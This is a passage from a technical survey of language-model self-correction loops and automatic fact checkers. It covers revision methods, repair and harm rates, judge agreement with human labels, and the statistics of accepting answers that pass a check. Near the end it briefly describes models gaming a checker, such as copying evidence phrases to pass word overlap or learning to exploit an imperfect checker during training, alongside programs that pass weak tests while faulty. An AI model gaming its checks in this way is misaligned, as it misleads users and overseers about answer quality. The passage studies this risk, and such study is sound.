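### Feedback from outside tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model check its answer with a tool, which is Google for factual questions. The model first reasons to an answer from memory, then writes search queries about it and reads up to 400 characters from the top page for each query. It then critiques the answer's plausibility and truth and writes a new answer. The program allows up to three corrections and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

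As a control, Gou and colleagues removed the search and had the model write the "evidence" itself, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. These are the shares of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, for 500 questions from each dataset.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, from memory | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
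| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |

Search accounts for most of the gain on all three datasets. With an older model, text-davinci-003, revising without search lowered the AmbigNQ score from 44.2% to 42.0%, while revising with search raised it to 50.0%. The pattern was similar for toxic language. When ChatGPT revised its text using a scoring tool, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 19.2% to 4.0%, but when it used its own scores, the chance rose to 22.3%.

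Chain-of-Verification can be extended by answering its questions from retrieved documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) describes such a system for engineering. The system drafts an answer from retrieved standards and design files, writes a question about each claim, and answers the question from the same documents with a confidence score. If confidence is low, it fetches more documents and tries the question again, a second search that LLM-Augmenter's simplest loop lacked. It flags any claims it still can't verify for an engineer to review.

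Joseph fine-tuned the models, so the reported results can't show how well the design works with a fixed model. The factual accuracy scores are also a problem. Joseph reports 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combined system, but Dhuliawala and colleagues had already published the same three figures for the plain draft and two versions of Chain-of-Verification on Llama's biographies.

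### The dispute over self-correction

By late 2023, several papers had reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments used the reference answers to decide when to stop. Stopping as soon as an answer is right prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, a request to try again also reveals that the model's last choice was wrong.

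Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without this help on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one revision | After two | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
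| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the reference answers, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5 lost almost half its score on CommonSenseQA after one revision, probably because the wrong options are plausible and a request to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight answers. Changing the wording of the request made GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fall less but did not improve it.

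Revision can also look more effective than it is when the first prompt is incomplete or the baseline uses fewer model calls. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that requires including given concepts, but their prompt for the draft did not clearly ask for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1. A revision loop also calls the model several times, and those calls could instead produce independent answers. On GSM8K, copies of ChatGPT that debated one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

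Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to about May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. The exception is tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, such as the lists in Chain-of-Verification. Correction also works when reliable outside feedback is available, such as the result of running a program, or when developers train the model to correct itself on a large set of examples. They think the main obstacle is getting reliable feedback, since models can usually fix a mistake once it has been reliably identified.

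Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first attempt had all the resources of the second. RARR searched only after the draft, so we can't separate the value of revising from the value of searching in its results. One of the CRITIC experiments comes closer to a fair test because it began with ReAct, which already searches while it reasons. Revising ChatGPT's ReAct answers raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. Most of the TriviaQA gain only made up for accuracy lost by using ReAct, since ChatGPT had scored 72.9% from memory.

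Sometimes the program can give feedback before the model's first attempt. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) had a stronger model explain a weaker model's past mistakes and stored the explanations. Adding relevant explanations and examples of correct solutions to the first prompt raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 66.0% without any revision.

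### Repair rate and harm rate

Accuracy before and after revision shows only the net effect. The repair rate, $r$, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate, $h$, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share $p$ of the first answers is right, one round of revision changes accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,h$$

Two hypothetical programs each revise answers to the same 100 questions. The first makes cautious revisions, correcting 25% of the wrong answers without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The second revises more freely and corrects 55% of the wrong answers, but it also makes 20% of the right answers wrong.

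| First answers | Program | Repaired | Harmed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 40 wrong | Cautious | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 60 right, 40 wrong | Bold | 22 | 12 | 70 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | Cautious | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | Bold | 11 | 16 | 75 |

With the weaker model, both programs raise accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. With the stronger model, the cautious program still raises accuracy, but the bold one lowers it. Revision raises accuracy only while $p$ is below $r/(r+h)$, which is about 73% for the bold program. A revision loop that worked well in 2023 could therefore lower a better model's accuracy, unless the loop's harm rate falls as the model improves.

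Few of these papers report both how often revision repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one, but the CRITIC results allow an estimate. Gou and colleagues also ran a version that used the reference answers to revise only wrong answers. Its gain over the first answers estimates the repair rate, and its lead over the ordinary version estimates the harm rate. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the reference answers also stop later rounds from spoiling an answer that an earlier round repaired.

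| Questions, with ChatGPT | First answers right | Repair rate | Harm rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 37% | 15% | +10.2 points |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 30% | 8% | +2.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 17% | 12% | +7.6 points |

Revision corrected a larger share of wrong answers on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA and made a smaller share of right answers wrong, but the net gain was less than a third as large. ChatGPT had already answered most of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that revision could make wrong.

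In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and how often it harmed right ones, using small open models on maths, code and tool use. In an ordinary loop on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B repaired 42.3% of its wrong answers in the first round and harmed 2.0% of its right ones. When they altered a number or condition in the copy of the problem that the model saw when revising, but left the checker's copy unchanged, the repair rate fell to 32.0% and the harm rate rose to 78.6%.

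In one of these stress tests, the model correctly calculated a charge of 75 dollars from a fee charged every 10 minutes, but only four of the checker's eight votes were to accept the answer. The altered problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the model revised its answer to 40 dollars, which received six votes to accept. The stress test is artificial, but the outdated page in the example of the town's mayor caused the same kind of harm.

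### More rounds and newer models

Most of the benefit usually comes in the first few rounds of revision. Averaged over three models, Self-Refine's score on the task with required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. Its code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and by less than a point in each of the next two. Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds gave most of the gain with CRITIC.

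When feedback is noisy, extra rounds of revision can keep lowering accuracy. In the GSM8K stress test, Wu and colleagues revised every answer regardless of the checker's decision, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 24.6% after one round, 12.2% after three and 11.6% after five. Stopping when most of the checker's votes accepted an answer kept accuracy at 69.0%. A more elaborate rule, which estimated the repair and harm rates from labelled examples, reached 72.2%, but this was not reliably better than never revising. In the ordinary loop, however, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. The right number of rounds therefore depends on the repair and harm rates, and the mathematics of repeated attempts describes exactly how.

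*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports milder effects for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. The first correction gave most of the improvement. When the program accepted a new answer only if it raised an automatic score, further rounds didn't help and sometimes made results slightly worse. When the program accepted every new answer, Qwen3-4B kept improving through round three, while Qwen3-8B peaked at round two. Filtering revisions by score helps only to the extent that the score reflects answer quality. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes how, in general, a checking loop removes only the errors its checker can detect.

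Experiments with newer models have not clearly settled the 2023 dispute. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek Flash solved 61.8% of maths problems with Self-Refine and 72.4% with a more structured method of checking its steps. The structured method used about 2.5 times as many tokens per problem, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) tests models that locate objects in images. Its results fit the earlier pattern, in that the model could refine its answer but couldn't identify which attempt was right.

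These 2026 experiments cover maths, other reasoning tasks, code, tool use and images, and many of the models are small. They don't measure how often the strongest current models repair or harm factual answers without outside evidence, so the losses that Huang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not apply to those models. Developers now train many models to reconsider their work before they reply, so the first answer that a surrounding program receives may already be a revision. The program would then have fewer easy mistakes to fix and more right answers that it could make wrong.

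## How well automatic checkers match human judgement

Checkers sometimes accept faulty answers and reject sound ones. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people label a set of answers and comparing their labels with the checker's. Four kinds of checker are common.

| Checker | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | A formula counts the words that the answer shares with the evidence |
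| Entailment model | A trained classifier estimates the probability that a sentence follows from a passage |
| Language model as judge | A general model reads the evidence and the answer in a prompt and writes a verdict |
| Claim-by-claim checking | A model splits the answer into atomic claims, and the program looks up and judges each one separately |

### Word overlap

LLM-Augmenter checked answers by word overlap, using KF1 in dialogue and recall alone for Wikipedia questions. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tests both measures. Language models wrote answers from a relevant passage, and four graduate students marked whether the passage supported each answer fully, partially or not at all. The comparison covers 544 answers, 85.3% of them fully supported. A positive correlation below means that the measure tends to score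 fully supported answers higher than the rest.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| Precision alone | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| KF1 | −0.10 |
| Recall alone | −0.14 |

KF1 and recall did slightly worse than chance because both give low scores to a short answer drawn from a long passage. On questions like these, a loop guided by KF1 would choose answers almost regardless of whether the evidence supports them, and a rise in KF1 would not show that hallucination had fallen.

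Switching to precision would be easy and would help, but it would still favour the museum answer with the wrong year. The partially supported answers in the test tended to be similar, with wording close to the passage and a few details changed.

KF1 does somewhat better in conversation, which is where LLM-Augmenter used it. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues collected human labels for about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems. Fully supported replies had a higher median overlap with the evidence than unsupported ones, but unsupported replies that copied long phrases scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. Replies such as "I'm not sure about this topic" had a lower median than unsupported ones, which fits the rejection of ChatGPT's cautious first reply about The Nirala's beer. The measures also did worse with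 long evidence, giving supported and unsupported replies nearly the same scores in the two datasets where the evidence averaged more than 200 words.

### Entailment models

An entailment model can in principle tell 1986 from 1987, because its training rewards it for judging what a text states. Gao and colleagues used one to score RARR's revisions automatically. Another model first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name. The entailment model then gives $\text{NLI}(e,s)$, the probability that snippet $e$ supports sentence $s$. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ sentences and a set of snippets $A$, the score is

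$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y}\ \max_{e \in A}\ \text{NLI}(e, s)$$

Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring snippet, and the answer gets the average of its sentence scores. Here is a two-sentence answer to the football question, with invented probabilities.

| Sentence | Snippet on transfers | Snippet on trophies | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juninho joined the Galaxy from São Paulo in 2013. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
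| São Paulo has won 12 international titles. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The answer scores $(0.97 + 0.95)/2 = 0.96$. If it gave 14 titles and the second sentence's score fell to 0.03, the average would still be 0.50, so a loop with a low threshold would accept a plain error. The formula can also be too strict. "Juninho joined from a club with 12 international titles" would score low because neither snippet supports all of it, even though the two together do. Because only the best snippet counts, a sentence gets a full score if one snippet supports it, even if another contradicts it.

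On the Natural Questions passages, the automatic score correlated with human labels at 0.74, but it tended to accept sentences that people rejected.

| Text | Supported, by human raters | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's drafts | 35.4 | 45.6 |
| After RARR | 43.4 | 54.9 |
| After EFEC | 48.3 | 64.3 |

The automatic score puts the three in the right order but is 10 to 16 points too high. On the conversational questions, the automatic and human scores for the revised texts differ by less than two points, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the error.

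### Citations that support half a sentence

Entailment models can also check citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions whose answers must cite passages. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite. ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence before checking it, so the one-sentence answer about Juninho would pass if it cited both snippets. To discourage irrelevant citations, citation precision gives a citation no credit if the cited passages together don't support the sentence, or if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can without it.

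Recall and precision both handle partial support poorly. Suppose an answer states that a museum opened in 1986 and has two million visitors a year, and cites a page that gives only the opening date. The sentence gets zero for recall, the same score as if the page were unrelated. If the answer also cites a second page that supports the whole sentence, the first page counts as irrelevant for precision, even though it supports half of the sentence. The automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

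An imperfect score can still help choose among answers. Sampling four ChatGPT answers to each question and keeping the one with the best citation recall raised recall on one set of questions from 73.6% to 84.8%. The same score was used to choose and grade the answers, but human raters also found that the citations had improved. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness, because an answer that just copies and cites the top passage gets almost perfect citation scores.

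*Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes two later changes. Some researchers have replaced the entailment model with a language model as judge. Another method, ALiiCE, splits sentences into atomic claims and checks the citations for each claim, which directly addresses sentences that are only partly supported.

### Language models as judges

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave automatic checkers a harder test in *RAGTruth*. They collected 17,790 responses in which six models answered everyday questions, described businesses or summarised news from supplied text. Two annotators marked the unsupported spans in each response and labelled each span as either conflicting with the evidence or baseless, and as either evident or subtle. They found at least one such span in 43.1% of responses. The labels measure grounding, so even a true claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as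 hallucination if the source doesn't mention it.

In a response about ultrasound scans in pregnancy, the model wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. The source recommended that range for 3D scans and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. Both numbers in the response appear in the source, but the model used the wrong range for the best pictures.

The table shows how well three detectors identified responses with at least one unsupported span. Precision is the share of responses flagged by the detector that people also flagged, and recall is the share of responses flagged by people that the detector also flagged.

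| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo caught almost all of the faulty responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged were sound. In a revision loop, it would have sent many sound answers back for changes that could have made them worse. The trained Llama model raised fewer false alarms but missed 19% of the faulty responses overall and 45% of the faulty news summaries.

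Niu and colleagues then used the trained detector to choose between responses from two weak language models. When they chose at random instead, 52.4% of the selected responses contained hallucination. Keeping only responses in which the detector found no hallucination reduced the rate to 19.3%, but left a response for only 328 of 450 cases. The detector therefore missed hallucination in nearly one in five of the responses it accepted.

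These results are dated, but new checkers are still tested partly on RAGTruth, which contains mistakes that models made in 2023. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public retrieval dataset with human labels fine enough to test detectors token by token. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it alongside RAGBench, a collection of about 100,000 examples.

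How often a checker's alarms are correct depends on how common errors are. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's responses contained hallucination, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's. If a hypothetical checker caught 95% of faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, 91% of its alarms would be correct for Llama but only 30% for GPT-4. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers a feedback loop tries to repair.

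Judges have improved as well. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, compares judges' verdicts on factual consistency with human labels. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 |

The two GPT models gave the same verdict as people about 91% of the time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), automatic judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. Two annotators had agreed with each other on 87.8% of a smaller set, so the better judges agreed with a person about as often as another person did. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

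High agreement with an automatic judge can also be weak evidence that the judge is reliable. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people reviewed a judge's verdicts on 100 responses. Two of them each endorsed more than 99% of the verdicts. The third disagreed with 7.9%, and this reviewer's agreement with the other two was barely better than chance. The paper treats the review as only a limited check.

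A checker that agrees well with human ratings on one kind of question may not do so on another. One existing faithfulness score had matched human ratings well in earlier work, but its correlation with them was only 0.07 on the multi-step legal questions of *KoBLEX* (2025). A judge with detailed legal guidelines reached 0.85 on the same questions.

### Checking claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic claims and counted how many a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a source $C$,

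$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. Three systems were asked for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 claims.

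Some errors were small changes to dates or qualifiers. Perplexity AI gave November 2023 as the date when the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia has November 2020. It also described the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims, a third differed from a sentence in Wikipedia by a date, number, name or similar detail. Supported sentences were about as likely to have a citation (36.0%) as unsupported ones (37.6%).

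Human checking is slow, so Min and colleagues also automated it. These are the scores with ChatGPT as the checker, first without and then with retrieved Wikipedia passages.

| Biographies by | Human annotators | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| Perplexity AI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

The table gives a rough check for self-preference, a judge's possible tendency to favour text written by its own model. Judging from memory, ChatGPT overrated its own biographies by 32 points. But it overrated those of InstructGPT, an earlier model from the same company, by 40, so this isn't evidence that it favoured its own writing in particular. The two models may share many factual errors. Retrieved passages cut the error to 7 points or less, although most of ChatGPT's remaining mistakes were still cases of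 accepting false claims. A proper test of self-preference would compare the judge's ratings with people's on equally good answers from its own model and from unrelated ones.

The best automatic checker, built on a small Llama model, scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7, almost exactly the human score. An accurate total is less useful to a revision loop, which needs to know which claims are unsupported. If 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a checker wrongly accepts 10 claims and wrongly rejects 10 others, it reports the correct total of 60. But the user receives 10 unsupported claims, and the loop tries to rewrite 10 supported ones. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as the checker, judged individual claims better than the Llama version, even though its totals were often further off.

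Later work uses the same method with different components. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks claims from model-written encyclopedia articles, partly against evidence from the web. A human expert agreed with 87.9% to 93.9% of its judge's "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. Agreement was lower for "refuted" because it is often unclear whether a page contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it. Many of the errors again cancelled out in the totals.

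A claim-level score can also rise because an answer contains less information, as partly happened when Chain-of-Verification shortened its biographies. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore also excludes prompts that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of refusals with every score. By that standard, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of ChatGPT, with similar precision but 61 claims per biography instead of 37. Huang also argues for measuring support, truth, informativeness and coverage separately.

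### How good the human labels are

People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) took 154 answers whose unsupported spans several people had marked, and scored each person against the majority of the others, as if that person were a detector. The average character-level F1 was only 0.65, and the average on a stricter measure that requires identical boundaries was 0.29. The paper also shows that a single prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the size of the labelled unit and the measure. Scores from different test sets therefore can't be ranked together. *OpenHalDet* (2026) tries to solve this by running many detectors under one protocol, but its labels are automatic and may contain errors.

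Human labels can also be too lenient. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply that rule by having five language models judge each summary sentence in four widely used datasets. In two of the datasets, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst verdict, whichever model did the judging. The other two gave mixed results. The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

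A checker can therefore get a high agreement score by applying the same lenient standard as the annotators. If engineers train or tune it on such labels, it may learn to pass a long answer that contains one false sentence, which is the kind of error that is most important for a revision loop to catch.

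## What can be proved about answers that pass a check

Users of a revision loop see only the answers that passed the check, so they need to know how often those answers are right. Calculating this with Bayes' rule requires both the checker's error rates and how often the model was right before the check.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate answer is right. Let $t$ be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share $pt$ of all candidates is then right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong but accepted, so

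$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a hypothetical checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It checks 100 of a model's answers to easy questions, of which 60% are right, and 100 to hard questions, of which 20% are right.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 18 |
| Wrong but accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87% | 53% |

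The checker is equally good at judging answers to easy and hard questions. But the model gives twice as many wrong answers to the hard ones and a third as many right ones, so almost half of the answers the checker accepts there are wrong.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

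Passing this check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5, whatever the odds were before. The formula also shows that reducing the checker's false acceptances would help more than reducing its false rejections. If the checker accepted every right answer, the chance that an accepted answer to a hard question is right would rise only from 53% to 56%, but halving the false acceptances would raise it to 69%. To reach 95%, the checker could accept only about 1.2% of wrong answers.

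Real checkers can fall far short of that. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published verdicts by eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, the models accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8. If a model is right 60% of the time, 73% of its accepted answers are right.

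Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges. When Iyengar took the majority of nine verdicts instead of one, the acceptance rate rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so $t/f$ fell slightly, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority vote cut false acceptances by a quarter and improved the results.

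In this calculation, "right" can mean either factually correct or grounded, as long as $p$, $t$ and $f$ all use the same meaning. A perfect test of grounding has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$ if "right" means grounded. If "right" means factually correct, the outdated page in the mayor example reverses these values to $t = 0$ and $f = 1$.

### Trying again until an answer passes

Suppose the program responds to a rejection by asking the same question again, with no feedback, and each attempt is independent. Then, for any one question, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is exactly as reliable as one accepted on the first.

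*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that retrying until an answer passes the check does not change the share of passing answers that are wrong. Let $s$ be the probability that an attempt passes and $b$ the probability that it passes and is wrong. The probability that attempt $j$ is the first to pass and is wrong is $(1-s)^{j-1}b$, because the previous $j-1$ attempts must all fail. Summing over all $j$ gives $b/s$, which is also the share of wrong answers among first attempts that pass.

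Retrying therefore makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but not that the answer will be right. Iyengar gives the probability of ending with a right answer after at most $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

For the hard questions above, this is 18% after one attempt and 38% after three. It cannot exceed the reliability of an accepted answer, $pt/s$, which is 53% here.

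The outlook is worse when a program gets a mix of easy and hard questions and can't identify the hard ones. Here is what happens to the 100 easy and 100 hard questions if the program retries each one until an answer passes.

| Attempt | Easy questions left | Hard questions left | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 96 | 75% |
| Second | 38 | 66 | 46 | 70% |
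| Third | 14 | 44 | 24 | 66% |

Easy questions pass sooner, so hard ones make up a growing share of those left. Later acceptances therefore become less reliable, even though the model and the checker have not changed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in maths. When human experts re-examined solutions that had passed an automatic check, the share of wrong ones increased with the number of attempts needed to pass. A program could therefore treat a high number of attempts as a warning that the accepted answer may be wrong.

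### Programs that pass their tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines this limit for models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Retrying can't make a weak model's accepted programs more reliable. If they are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, no amount of retrying will let the weak model match the strong one, contrary to what some researchers had hoped.

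Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program was correct. In one task, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list, but its program also rounded each number down to an integer. The program passed because the original tests used only integers. Weaker models wrote more of these faulty but passing programs relative to their correct ones, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried.

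The experiment also gave one point for a correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for a faulty program that passed, and gave zero points when no program passed. With a four-point penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. Across the experiments it was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. For some models, reliability fell only gradually and the best limit was much higher, especially when the penalty for mistakes was small.

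By the acceptance calculation, if a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that attempt has a probability above $c/(1+c)$ of being right. With $c = 2$ the threshold is 67%, so the program in the table above should stop after two attempts. With $c = 4$ the threshold is 80%, and the program shouldn't attempt these questions at all.

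Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones. With these values, programs accepted on the first, second and third attempts are right 84%, 58% and 42% of the time. If a faulty program is as harmful as a correct one is useful, the third attempt does more harm than good.

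A checker's false acceptance rate also depends on the model it checks. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. These rates are shares of the wrong programs, so they don't contradict the earlier result, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every right program passes. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would then be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch. Engineers who upgrade the model therefore need to measure the checker's error rates again.

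### When feedback changes the next attempt

In a revision loop, unlike in these experiments, the model receives a message about what went wrong. Stroebl and colleagues note that Chain-of-Verification fits their analysis poorly, since it improves one answer instead of accepting or rejecting many. In a loop like LLM-Augmenter's, $p$, $t$ and $f$ can all change between the first attempt and the second, so the ceiling on retries doesn't apply.

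Feedback can make accepted answers more likely to be right. Suppose it raises the model's success rate on the hard questions from 20% to 40%, while the checker still accepts 20% of wrong answers. An answer accepted on the second attempt is then right 75% of the time, compared with 53% without feedback.

But feedback can also make wrong answers more likely to pass. If the checker counts shared words and the feedback message says the answer is inconsistent with the evidence, the model can pass by copying more phrases from the evidence, whether or not it corrects the mistake. If the revised answers are right 40% of the time, as before, but the checker now accepts 60% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right only 50% of the time. The model is twice as accurate as it was without feedback, yet its accepted answers are less reliable. The checker's error rates on first answers could therefore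 make revised answers look much more reliable than they are.

The risk is greater if developers train on accepted answers, as proposed for LLM-Augmenter's Policy. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task.

False rejections also do more harm in a revision loop, because a retry can spoil a right answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) weighs repairs against harm among the rejected answers alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the hypothetical checker would reject 95 right answers and 40 wrong ones in every thousand. To break even, retries would have to fix the rejected wrong answers at about 2.4 times the rate at which they spoil the rejected right ones.

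### Conformal factuality

Anyone using the acceptance calculation has to know $p$, $t$ and $f$ for the questions at hand. Conformal factuality gives a guarantee without estimating any of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide how cautious a prediction should be. The idea is to make an answer less specific until it is probably true. A model might be wrong about the farm where Abraham Lincoln was born, for example, but right that he was born in Kentucky. In practice, the program deletes doubtful claims:

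1. Collect $n$ questions like those the system will face. Have the model answer them, split each answer into atomic claims, and label every claim as factual or not.
2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be factual, from an entailment model or a language model, for instance.
3. For each of the $n$ answers, note the highest score that any false claim received. Only a threshold at least that high would have removed every false claim from the answer.
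4. Choose the share of answers that may still contain a false claim, $\alpha$. Sort the $n$ noted scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold, and join the rest into a reply.

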